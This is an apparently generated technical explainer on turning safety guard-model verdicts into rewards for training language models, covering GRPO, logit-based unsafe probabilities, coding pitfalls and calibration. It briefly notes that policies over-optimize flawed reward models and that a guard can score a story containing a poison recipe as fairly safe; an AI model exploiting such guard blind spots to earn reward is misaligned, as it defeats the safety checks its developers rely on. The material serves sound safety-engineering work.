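# Turning the verdicts of safety guard models into rewards for training language models

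## Background on guard models and training by reward

A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers usually use one to screen what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers, but they can also use its labels in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce responses, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If a guard model does the scoring, the model in training (the *policy*) should learn to produce less harmful text. Each score must be a number, but most guard models output a word. Developers can convert the word into a number in several ways, and their choices change what the policy learns.

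### What a guard model reads and writes

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for guard models. It is the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned on roughly three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that an in-house team labelled by hand. Its input is a single block of text with four parts: an instruction to check either the user's messages or the AI agent's, a numbered list of hazard categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required answer format.

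In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent replies "Go to the zoo, steal one." The guard classifies the user's message as "safe". It classifies the agent's reply separately, and outputs "unsafe" followed on a second line by the code for criminal planning, the third category on the list.

Later versions keep this layout. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, with categories that run from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (code interpreter abuse). If a response falls into two categories, the verdict might be "unsafe" followed by "S1,S2". When the guard judges a response, the conversation must also include the user's message for context, but the verdict covers only the last message.

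The word "unsafe" here means "violates a category on this list". Inan and colleagues trained the guard to follow the list by deleting the violated categories from its input for some harmful examples and changing the correct label to "safe". The same response can therefore get either verdict, depending on the list. This matters more in training than in filtering, because in training the list determines what the policy is penalized for. Category S6 in Meta's default list covers specialized financial, medical or legal advice, so a developer who trains with the default list without reading it may penalize detailed answers to ordinary medical questions.

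### Guard models in use in 2026

Many other guards follow the same design with a different base model and a different list of categories. Examples are ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, WildGuard and a guard from NVIDIA that covers 23 categories in nine languages. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) does not score them against its own classifiers because their lists differ too much. For the same reason, one cannot swap guards as a source of reward and expect the same training target.

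Guard models also differ in the labels they use. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the possible pairs as safe/unsafe, harmful/unharmful and yes/no, depending on each guard's instructions. Some guards give more than one verdict. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), WildGuard detects harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals, and *TRACE* (2026) describes the same three outputs for PolyGuard. The refusal verdict adds information because a response can be safe without being a refusal.

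Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has three levels instead of two. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "Unsafe" as harmful in most scenarios, "Safe" as safe in most scenarios, and "Controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. Because the team had few natural examples of the middle level, it trained one model to flag more and another to flag less, ran both on data that neither had seen, and labeled content "Controversial" where they disagreed. The middle level therefore marks the region near the boundary between the other two more than a distinct kind of content. To get a two-way verdict, users can count controversial content as unsafe, which the report calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. For responses, the guard also outputs a category and whether the response is a refusal.

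Some newer guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, reason in text before they give a label. *CourtGuard* (2026) ran the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard and extracted a 0 for safe or a 1 for unsafe, plus category codes, from the final part of its output. *TRACE* lists Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard as centred on reasoning, and Octopus as returning a numerical score and an explanation along with its label.

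Jev is a commercial judge that writes no text. It takes a fixed yes/no question, such as whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm, and returns the probability that the answer is yes. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used Jev to train two policies in *Jev-as-a-Reward*.

### Training a model by reward

Training by reward repeats three steps. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, a scorer gives each response a number, and an optimizer slightly adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable.

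To write this down, let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward. The aim is to raise the average reward over the responses the policy produces. The direction in which to move the parameters is the *policy gradient*, here in the form with a baseline that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives:

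$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(R(x,y) - b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The first factor is a number that sets the size and sign of the step in that direction. The *baseline* $b(x)$ is a typical reward for this prompt, and the difference $R - b$ is the *advantage*. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

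The derivation starts from the average reward for one prompt, which is the sum over all possible responses of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$. The reward of a given text does not depend on $\theta$, so the derivative acts only on the probability. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ puts a probability back in front of every term, which turns the sum into an average over sampled responses that we can estimate from a handful of samples. Subtracting the baseline leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one and the extra terms cancel. But it does reduce noise. Suppose every response to a prompt earns between 0.8 and 1. Without a baseline, each sample pushes its own probability up, and the policy learns which samples were better only from small differences between large pushes. With a baseline of 0.9, samples that earn less than 0.9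 push their own probability down.

Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, takes it from the other samples. The policy writes a *group* of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

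Every token of a response gets the same advantage. For example, if four responses have rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.34. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.18, 0.59, −0.29 and −1.47. The update raises the probability of the first two responses and lowers that of the last two, the fourth most.

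Doubling every reward and adding three changes the mean and the standard deviation but leaves the four advantages the same, because GRPO uses only the relative spacing of rewards within a group. A developer can therefore score safe and unsafe responses as 1 and 0 or as 1 and −1 with the same result, provided that nothing else enters the reward. For the same reason, a group with rewards of 0.99 and 0.98 produces advantages as large as a group with 1 and 0. A variant named Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, so the size of the gap does matter there. In both versions, if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that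 this holds however many of the responses were wrong.

The full GRPO objective puts two brakes on the update:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as the optimizer takes repeated steps on the same samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good response stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled, and a bad one stops once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. This limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

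The second brake, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, limits how far the policy drifts over the whole run. The KL divergence measures how far the current policy's distribution over text has moved from that of the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy favours text to which the reference gives little probability. The weight $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. *DeepSeekMath* gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Reward models have flaws, and an unconstrained policy will eventually find text that scores well for bad reasons. Settings vary a lot. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and $\beta = 0.04$, while Lee and colleagues trained against their safety judge with 8 responses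 per prompt and, in their main setting, $\beta = 0.001$. The textbook reports that many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty entirely, but those recipes often score answers that a program can check, and a guard's verdict on harm is much easier to exploit.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an older method, introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It uses the same clipping, but it trains a second model to predict the expected reward at each token and takes its baseline from that prediction instead of from a group.

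### The optimizer needs a number

Every formula above needs a numerical reward, but a guard model writes its verdict as a word, such as "unsafe". Off-the-shelf software does not always convert the verdict into a score. Mozilla.ai's documentation for its *Llama Guard* wrapper describes an output with a true-or-false verdict, the category codes and the raw text, and a score field that stays empty. A developer can assign 1 to "safe" and 0 to "unsafe" and start training. But the guard computes a probability for each possible token before it writes one, and Inan and colleagues point out that a classifier score can be derived from the probability of the first token. The developer therefore has to decide whether to use that score, and in what form.

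The guard's internal gradients cannot be passed directly back to the policy, because the guard reads finished text, and ordinary derivatives do not pass through the random sampling of tokens that produces it. The policy gradient avoids this problem by treating the reward as a constant multiplier, as in the derivation above. The policy therefore learns from the guard only through the rewards given to its sampled responses. Two guards that assign the same rewards to the same samples produce the same update, even if one is much better at identifying why a response is harmful. A category code or written explanation has no effect unless someone converts it into part of the reward. The guard's judgement of a response that the policy never samples has no effect either. An incorrect reward changes the policy as strongly as a correct reward of the same size.

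### Calibration, attack success and over-refusal

Since so much rests on those numbers, it helps to know whether they mean what they appear to mean. A guard is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: among all verdicts that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Liu and colleagues compute it by sorting $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, and comparing the accuracy in each bin with its average confidence:

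$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{Acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{Conf}(B_m)\big|$$

For example, suppose a guard gives 200 verdicts. In 150 of them its confidence averages 0.97, and 135 (90%) are correct. In the other 50 its confidence averages 0.75, and 30 (60%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.07 and 0.15. Weighting them by each group's share of the verdicts, three quarters and one quarter, gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09, where zero is perfect calibration. ECE ignores the direction of a gap, so overconfidence and underconfidence raise it equally.

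Besides calibration, which describes the guard, two measures describe the trained policy. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful test requests to which the policy gives a harmful answer. Lee and colleagues, for instance, measure it on 300 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, whose own classifier labels the harmful answers. *Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a Linux machine. Lee and colleagues measure it as the share of refusals on 250 safe prompts from the XSTest test set and 1,319 from OR-Bench-Hard.

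Attack success rate and over-refusal rate mean little separately, since a policy that refuses everything scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Both also depend on a model to label responses (Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to label refusals), so a harmful answer that the labelling model misses lowers the attack success rate just as a real refusal would.

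## Reading an unsafe probability from the guard's output

The token probabilities behind a guard's "safe" verdict show how close the guard came to writing "unsafe", which the verdict alone does not. They are easy to read with Llama Guard because the label comes first in the output and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in its tokenizer, as Inan and colleagues note. Meta kept the method for Llama Guard 2. In a Hugging Face thread titled *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, the user ctdfuji quoted Meta's one-sentence description of it and asked for code. The replies contain several of the mistakes this section covers.

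### One forward pass

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fill in the guard's official template with the category list, the user's prompt and the policy's response. Stop exactly where the guard would begin to write.
2. Run the guard once over this text without generating anything. The result is a table of raw scores, called *logits*, with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary.
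3. Take the last row. It holds the scores for whichever token would come next, which should be the label.
4. Pick two numbers out of that row: the score of "unsafe", $z_u$, and the score of "safe", $z_s$.
5. Normalize them against each other:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_u - z_s)}}$$

Suppose the scores are 14.2 for "unsafe" and 12.0 for "safe". The difference, 2.2, is the log-odds, and $e^{2.2}$ is about 9.03. The unsafe probability is therefore 9.03 / 10.03, or 0.90. Scores of 3.2 and 1.0 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

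The standard softmax turns logits into probabilities by dividing by a sum over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. The formula above divides by the sum of only two terms, those for "unsafe" and "safe". If the full softmax gives "unsafe" 0.891 and "safe" 0.099, with 0.01 spread over everything else, the formula gives 0.891 / 0.990 = 0.90, as before. This is the probability of "unsafe" given that the guard writes one of the two labels. It doesn't establish that the response has a 90% chance of being harmful.

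Step 1 needs the user's real message. SISL's *Llamaguard* page documents the scorer in ASTRA-RL, a toolkit from a Stanford laboratory. For convenience, the scorer accepts a response on its own and puts "Hello!" before it as the user's turn. A response such as "Yes, about twice that much" then looks harmless, even if the question that prompted it makes it harmful.

Training code scores many responses at once, which complicates step 3. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so software pads the short ones with filler tokens. If the filler goes on the right, the last row of scores for a short text belongs to a filler token and is meaningless. Padding on the left avoids this, as does reading the row for each text's last real token.

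Numerical precision can also matter. SISL's scorer runs the guard in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about two significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so logits in that range give log-odds in steps of 0.125. Near the middle of the scale, $p$ then jumps from 0.500 to 0.531. This is harmless for filtering, but in training it can give two slightly different responses the same reward.

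### The wrong token and the wrong position

The first code sample in the thread computes probabilities for every position and every token, then tests whether the whole table exceeds 0.5. PyTorch, the library it uses, can't treat a table as a single true or false, so the program stops with an error. This mistake is less serious than the others, which let the code run.

A second sample generates the verdict and prints each token with its probability. When a user feels low and the reply advises getting drunk in a bar, it prints "unsafe" at 0.9747. When a user asks how to kill a Linux process and the reply is correct, it prints "safe" at 0.9998. Each figure is the probability of the token the guard generated, so using these figures as harm scores would rate the Linux answer as more harmful than the drinking advice. One participant points out that the numbers can't be used with a threshold, and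 another asks how to get the final probability of each class.

The reply to that question reads two fixed columns of the table, 19193 for "safe" and 39527 for "unsafe". But the earlier printout shows the ID of "unsafe" as 39257. The printout is better evidence because its code used the tokenizer to decode an ID that the model had generated. The code in the reply swaps two digits, so it reads the score of an unrelated token.

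Reading the wrong token's probability raises no error. The unrelated token has a tiny probability, so $p$ is near zero for most responses and nearly everything looks safe. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so it turns meaningless differences in the fifth decimal place into full-size advantages, and the policy learns from noise. The fix is to encode the word "unsafe" with the guard's own tokenizer, check that the result is one token, and use that token's ID. This should be repeated for every new guard, because token IDs are specific to a tokenizer and a different base model usually has a different tokenizer.

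Looking up the correct token ID at the wrong position also gives a wrong score without raising an error. In the Llama Guard 2 printout, the label is the first token generated, but SISL's code for Llama Guard 3 is written for output with a double newline first and the label after it. If a developer reads Llama Guard 3's first position, the double newline may hold 0.99999 of the probability, with perhaps 0.000004 on "unsafe" and 0.000001 on "safe". Normalizing over the two labels then gives $p = 0.8$, which looks like an ordinary score.

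The reverse mistake occurs when the template already ends with the double newline and the code adds another, so the guard scores text in a format it was not trained on. Having the guard generate a few complete verdicts and printing their tokens one by one shows whether the label comes first or second. If it comes second, the code can append the newline token to the input and read the row of logits that token produces.

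A quick test catches most of these errors. The guard judges a hundred responses, some of them plainly harmful, and for each one produces both a written verdict (always choosing the most probable token) and $p$. The value of $p$ should be above 0.5 when the verdict is "unsafe" and below 0.5 when it is "safe". Apart from a few cases where $p$ is very close to 0.5, disagreements point to a fault in the code.

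### Probability outside the two labels

A guard's vocabulary usually holds several versions of the same word, such as "unsafe", "Unsafe", and "unsafe" with a space in front, and the guard may divide its probability among them. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) list three spellings for each label and add up the probabilities within each list. Their model learns to rank by the logarithm of the "safe" total divided by the "unsafe" total, which is the negative of the log-odds of "unsafe".

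Suppose a guard puts 0.55 on "unsafe", 0.15 on the version with a space and 0.02 on the capitalized one, against 0.25 on "safe" and 0.01 on "Safe". The totals are 0.72 and 0.26, so $p$ is 0.72 / 0.98, which is about 0.73. Reading only the two main spellings gives 0.55 / 0.80, which is about 0.69. A constant error of this size would hardly matter, but the split between spellings can vary from one response to the next, and the reward varies with it.

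The remaining 0.02 of probability in this example is on tokens that are not labels. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language-model behaviour, divides the total probability of the "yes" tokens by the total for all "yes" and "no" tokens. It separately computes how much of the full probability the answer tokens hold together. This second number, the *coverage*, is worth storing with every score. If a guard gives "unsafe" 0.02 and "safe" 0.01, then $p = 0.67$, but the score is nearly worthless because the coverage is only 0.03.

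Low coverage can mean that the position or template is wrong, or that the model never learned the output format. When Inan and colleagues tested Llama 2 on the Llama Guard task without fine-tuning it, the model produced only malformed outputs, and they recorded its score as zero. Two-way normalization would still have returned a probability for every input.

Many interfaces to hosted models return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) reads answer probabilities through an interface that returns the top five. The study adds up the probabilities of the valid answers among those five and flags any case where the total is below 0.90. It excludes flagged cases from analyses that need a complete distribution, and does not guess the missing values.

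The usual problem with a two-label guard is that one label is missing from the list of top tokens. The missing label's probability is then at most that of the fifth token shown. If "unsafe" has probability 0.97 and the fifth token has 0.0004, "safe" has at most 0.0004, and $p$ lies between 0.9996 and 1. This range barely affects a reward of $1 - p$, but the log-odds could be any value from 7.8 up. Code that sets the missing label's probability to zero makes the log-odds infinite. It also assigns exactly $p = 0$ to every response where "unsafe" is missing, so responses with different scores become tied. Running an open guard on one's own hardware avoids the problem because it gives the probabilities of all tokens.

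### Scores for single categories

A developer may want to know how strongly a response violates one category, for instance to penalize help with weapons more than specialized advice. The guard writes the category code after the label, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For the drinking advice, the printout lists 0.9747 for "unsafe", 0.9992 for the newline, 1.0000 for "S" and 0.7283 for "2". The probability that the output begins with "unsafe" and then S2 is therefore 0.709. Most of the gap between 0.975 and 0.709 is probability that the guard assigned to other codes after the same label.

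SISL's scorer computes the unsafe probability without generating text. It appends the tokens for a double newline, "unsafe", a newline and the chosen category code to the conversation, runs one forward pass, and reads each appended token's probability from the model's output at the previous position. It then adds the logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiates the sum, because the product of many small numbers can round to zero in computer arithmetic. If no category is chosen, the appended sequence ends after "unsafe".

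In the documentation's examples, the claim that ibuprofen works against any illness scores 0.912 under specialized advice and 0.00016 under privacy violations. A sentence that reveals someone's credit card number scores 0.0007 under specialized advice and 0.996 under privacy violations.

The scorer uses the full softmax at each step and never divides by the probability of "safe", so its overall score differs slightly from $p$. Normally, nearly all the probability lies on the expected newline and the two labels, and the difference is negligible. If the newline is missing or doubled, however, every score drops towards zero, which at least makes the fault visible.

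The product can mislead when a response violates several categories. Llama Guard lists violated categories separated by commas, so the product for S2 measures how likely S2 is to be listed first. A response that violates both S1 and S2 may score high on S1 and almost zero on S2.

Some codes also begin with the same characters. Llama Guard's list includes S1 and S10 to S14, so if the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, the probability of "S" followed by "1" includes all of them. *Prompt framing* handles the same problem in numerical answers, where "2" can be the start of "20", by counting a single digit only if the next token ends the output. The equivalent for category codes is to require a comma or the end of the output after the digit.

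Inan and colleagues avoid both problems by putting a single category in the prompt and reading the first token as usual. The verdict then concerns only that category, and the order of a list does not affect it. This method requires one pass for each category, or fourteen for the full list of Llama Guard 3.

### Guards that answer yes or no

For guards that answer a question, the calculation is the same with "yes" in place of "unsafe", but choosing where to read the probability takes more care. WildGuard writes its three verdicts as a form with named fields. Lee and colleagues let it write the form once, choosing the most probable token each time, and took the probability of "yes" normalized against "no" after "Harmful response:" and after "Response refusal:". One run thus supplies a harm probability for harmful prompts and a refusal probability for harmless ones. But WildGuard predicts each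 field from text that includes its earlier answers. If it narrowly chose "yes" in one field, the probabilities in later fields are conditioned on that "yes" and don't reflect how close the choice was.

Google's guard, described in *ShieldGemma* (2024), receives one safety rule at a time and must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", where "Yes" means a violation. Its formula has two extra settings:

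$$p = \frac{e^{\mathrm{LL}(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{\mathrm{LL}(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{\mathrm{LL}(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

LL is the log-likelihood of the token, so with $T = 1$ the exponential is the token's probability. The published tests used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, which reduces the formula to plain two-way normalization.

The *temperature* $T$ divides the log-odds. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.3, then $p$ is 0.67, and $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.59. Raising $T$ changes the distance between two responses' values of $p$ but never changes which response ranks higher.

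The constant $\alpha$ pulls every value towards one half, most strongly when the two labels hold little probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.64 instead of 0.67, while 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.52 instead of 0.67. A positive $\alpha$ therefore acts as a soft version of the coverage check. It can also change the ranking, since two responses with the same log-odds but different coverage no longer get the same score.

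*ShieldGemma* needs a separate pass for each rule and takes the largest probability as the overall score. A response with 0.2 for hate speech, 0.6 for dangerous content and 0.1 for harassment gets 0.6. A policy trained on this maximum is not rewarded for reducing the two smaller values. That is fine if any one violation makes a response unacceptable, but a response with three borderline problems scores the same as a response with one.

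IBM's guard also answers "Yes" for unsafe and "No" for safe. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) sums the probabilities of the different spellings of each word among the top few tokens, which combines two of the remedies above. While building the guard, the team also used the resulting scores to choose examples for human annotation. They sorted 11,000 unlabelled examples by the larger of the two scores, lowest first, and sent 1,000 of the least certain to annotators. For the first examples in that order, both scores were about 0.5.

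### Guards that reason before the label

A guard that writes its reasoning first has no label at the first position. One must let it finish reasoning, find the place where the label begins, and read the two scores there. The number then depends on the reasoning that the guard happened to write. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a moderation model of this type, and defines its target as the probability of a violation given the instruction, the policy and the content. The reasoning does not appear in that definition. A probability read after one sampled piece of reasoning $r$ is a different quantity, and the two are related by an average over all the reasoning that the guard might have produced:

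$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

Here $x$ is the guard's input and $p_k$ is the unsafe probability after the $k$-th sample of reasoning. The sum over all possible reasoning is intractable, so the approximation on the right averages $p_k$ over $K$ samples.

Suppose five samples for one borderline response give 0.99, 0.98, 0.03, 0.99 and 0.96. The average is 0.79. A developer who drew only the third sample would have recorded a safe response with great confidence. If the reasoning always ends in a firm conclusion, each $p_k$ is close to 0 or 1, and the average behaves like a count of votes. Its standard error at this value is about 0.18 with five samples and 0.09 with twenty. (Not every guard that reasons is so decided. Jiang and colleagues describe the probabilities of deliberating judges as excessively flat.)

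If the guard always chooses the most probable token, it generates the same reasoning each time. This makes the score repeatable, which is convenient for debugging, but the probability of all other lines of reasoning remains unknown.

Averaging adds a lot of computation to training. Lee and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each of 32 prompts at every step. With five samples of reasoning per response, a reasoning guard would have to generate 1,280 explanations per step, while a guard that puts the label first would need one pass per response, or 256 in total. Averaging follows from the rules of probability, but how many samples it takes to get a stable reward is an open question.

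A guard can also give the label first and explain it afterwards. *ShieldGemma*'s prompt asks for this order, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. Its first token is a category code, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons or "sec" for safe, and it writes the explanation only if the user lets it continue.

Lin and colleagues report the probability of the chosen code as the confidence, and they classify a text as unsafe if that confidence reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.8 for responses. This confidence is the wrong number for a reward because it leaves out the probability of the other unsafe codes. For example, a response might get 0.35 for property infringement, 0.30 for economic crimes, 0.05 for hacking and 0.30 for "sec". The rule would classify it as safe because the top code has only 0.35, although the unsafe codes add up to 0.70. Summing the probabilities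 of all the unsafe codes and dividing by the total including "sec" gives an unsafe probability comparable with that of other guards.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether explaining first improves the verdict. They trained one version of the guard on two million labelled examples and gave a second version further training with GRPO, which rewarded it for the right verdict and category. They ran each version with the explanation first and with the verdict first on eight groups of benchmarks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of violations a guard finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

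| F1 | No GRPO, label first | No GRPO, explanation first | GRPO, label first | GRPO, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 80.63 | 78.34 | 80.58 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.51 | 76.42 | 78.21 | 78.55 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 | 74.19 | 76.46 | 79.34 |
| Attacks, responses | 83.79 | 82.10 | 83.86 | 83.55 |

Without GRPO, the label-first order scored higher than explaining first in all eight groups, four of which are in the table. With GRPO, explaining first scored higher in six of the eight, but the gain exceeded one point only on multilingual prompts. For scoring responses, which is what a reward has to do, the final scores of the two orders differed by 0.3 points. Lin and colleagues released the label-first version without GRPO, mainly for speed.

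F1 measures verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show which order gives better probabilities. It does suggest that a developer who reads the reward from this guard's first token loses little accuracy and gets a score that needs only one pass and doesn't change between runs.

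## What the unsafe probability does and does not measure

The guard's confidence, its accuracy and the severity of a response are easy to confuse. *Confidence* is the larger of the unsafe probability $p$ and $1-p$, the probability the guard gives to the label it would write. *Accuracy* at that confidence is the share of such labels that are correct, and measuring it requires independently labelled responses. *Severity* is how much damage the response could do. A value of $p = 0.9$ means the guard's confidence is 0.9. It indicates accuracy only if the guard is well calibrated, and it does not measure severity.

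### A mild violation can outscore a grave one

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a chemist takes revenge on his landlord. One response ends by urging readers to scratch their own landlords' cars. In another, the chemist poisons the landlord, and the dialogue contains a correct recipe for the poison. The guard might give the first response an unsafe probability of $p = 0.96$, because the text explicitly encourages vandalism, and the second $p = 0.20$, because most stories about poisonings are harmless. If the reward is $1-p$, the rewards are 0.04 and 0.80, so the update makes the recipe more likely.

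Both probabilities could be perfectly calibrated without measuring how severe the harm would be. If one in five stories of the second kind contains a working recipe, 0.20 is the right number. But if the recipe is a thousand times as harmful as the advice about cars, the story's expected harm is 0.20 × 1,000 = 200, compared with 0.96 for the other response.

The reason lies in how developers train guards. Take a set of texts that the guard cannot tell apart, and let $q$ be the share of them with the label "unsafe". The average training loss on these texts is

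$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and it is lowest at $p = q$. Training therefore pushes $p$ towards the frequency of the label. A mild violation and a grave one carry the same label, so severity affects $p$ only indirectly, for instance if annotators agree more often about grave cases.

The frequency also depends on who does the labelling. Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses, many of them borderline, as harmful or harmless. The two labellers' agreement was only 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

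### How well calibrated guards are

The broadest test of calibration is a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which ran nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. Seven of the datasets contain user prompts, four contain responses, and one contains jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and the responses to them. The guards were the first three versions of Llama Guard, two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, two classifiers from the HarmBench benchmark, MD-Judge and WildGuard.

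A reward depends on how a guard scores responses. On the four response datasets, the guards' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.114 for MD-Judge to 0.280 for one of the HarmBench classifiers. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 0.10 poor. Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.240, with 0.111 on WildGuardTest responses and 0.323 on BeaverTails responses.

Six of the nine guards, including all three versions of Llama Guard, were overconfident. Most of their verdicts had a confidence above 0.9, and more of those were wrong than that confidence implies. The error rates show whether a guard leans towards "safe" or "unsafe". On WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 3 missed 35.6% of the harmful responses and flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones. On the HarmBench responses, it missed 3.7% and flagged 35.3%. Training on a guard's verdicts rewards the harmful responses it misses and penalizes the harmless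 ones it flags, so a developer needs both error rates as well as the ECE.

In a 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues found an ECE of 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard on 1,609 responses from WildGuardTest. Liu and colleagues had found 0.111 and 0.159 for the same two guards on nearly the same responses. Liu and colleagues cut responses off at 500 tokens, and Lee and colleagues left out 100 responses that they had used to set a threshold, but neither difference looks large enough to explain the gap. ECE also depends on the number of bins and on how the code formats the input and reads the scores, so comparing guards within one paper is safer than comparing them across papers.

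Jiang and colleagues report a smooth calibration error, which replaces the bins with a weighted average over neighbouring scores so that a small change in one score can't move a response into a different bin. Their own model, the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), is in the last row.

| Model | BeaverTails | WildGuardMix | CoSApien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.169 |
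| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.092 | 0.042 | 0.156 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.141 | 0.076 | 0.177 |
| CSRM | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.076 |

The CoSApien benchmark uses unusual rule sets, such as one for a game studio that allows bloody fights but not severed limbs. Llama Guard 3's error on it is more than three times its error on WildGuardMix. A developer who writes a custom category list should therefore not rely on calibration figures measured with a standard list. CSRM was trained on examples from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix but not from CoSApien, so the last column gives the fairest comparison.

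All these figures are for finished or nearly finished responses. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave guards only the first ten tokens of a response and compared $p$ with the share of 16 sampled continuations that turned out unsafe. On responses by Qwen3-8B, Llama Guard 3's ECE was between 0.25 and 0.42, depending on the prompts. These numbers are weak evidence of its calibration on whole responses, because the guard was built to judge the text it is given, not to predict the rest. But training runs usually cap the length of responses (Lee and colleagues stopped at 512 tokens), and for a response that hits the cap, $p$ covers only the part that the policy wrote.

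### Confident misses

A guard can have a low ECE and still make the errors that matter most in training. On WildGuardTest, 267 of the 1,609 responses (16.6%) were harmful. A guard that gave every response $p = 0.166$ would have an ECE of zero, because it would label everything "safe" with 83.4% confidence and be right 83.4% of the time. It would also give every response the same reward.

A more useful test counts *confident misses*, the harmful responses that a guard passes as safe with high confidence. Lee and colleagues compared guards at the same *delegation rate*, the share of responses that would go to a second judge. For each guard, they set aside the 19.4% of responses on which it was least confident and counted the errors among the rest.

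| Judge | ECE | Confident misses | Confident false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.049 | 29 (10.9% of harmful responses) | 4 |
| WildGuard | 0.056 | 33 (12.4%) | 1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 0.014 | 30 (11.2%) | 0 |

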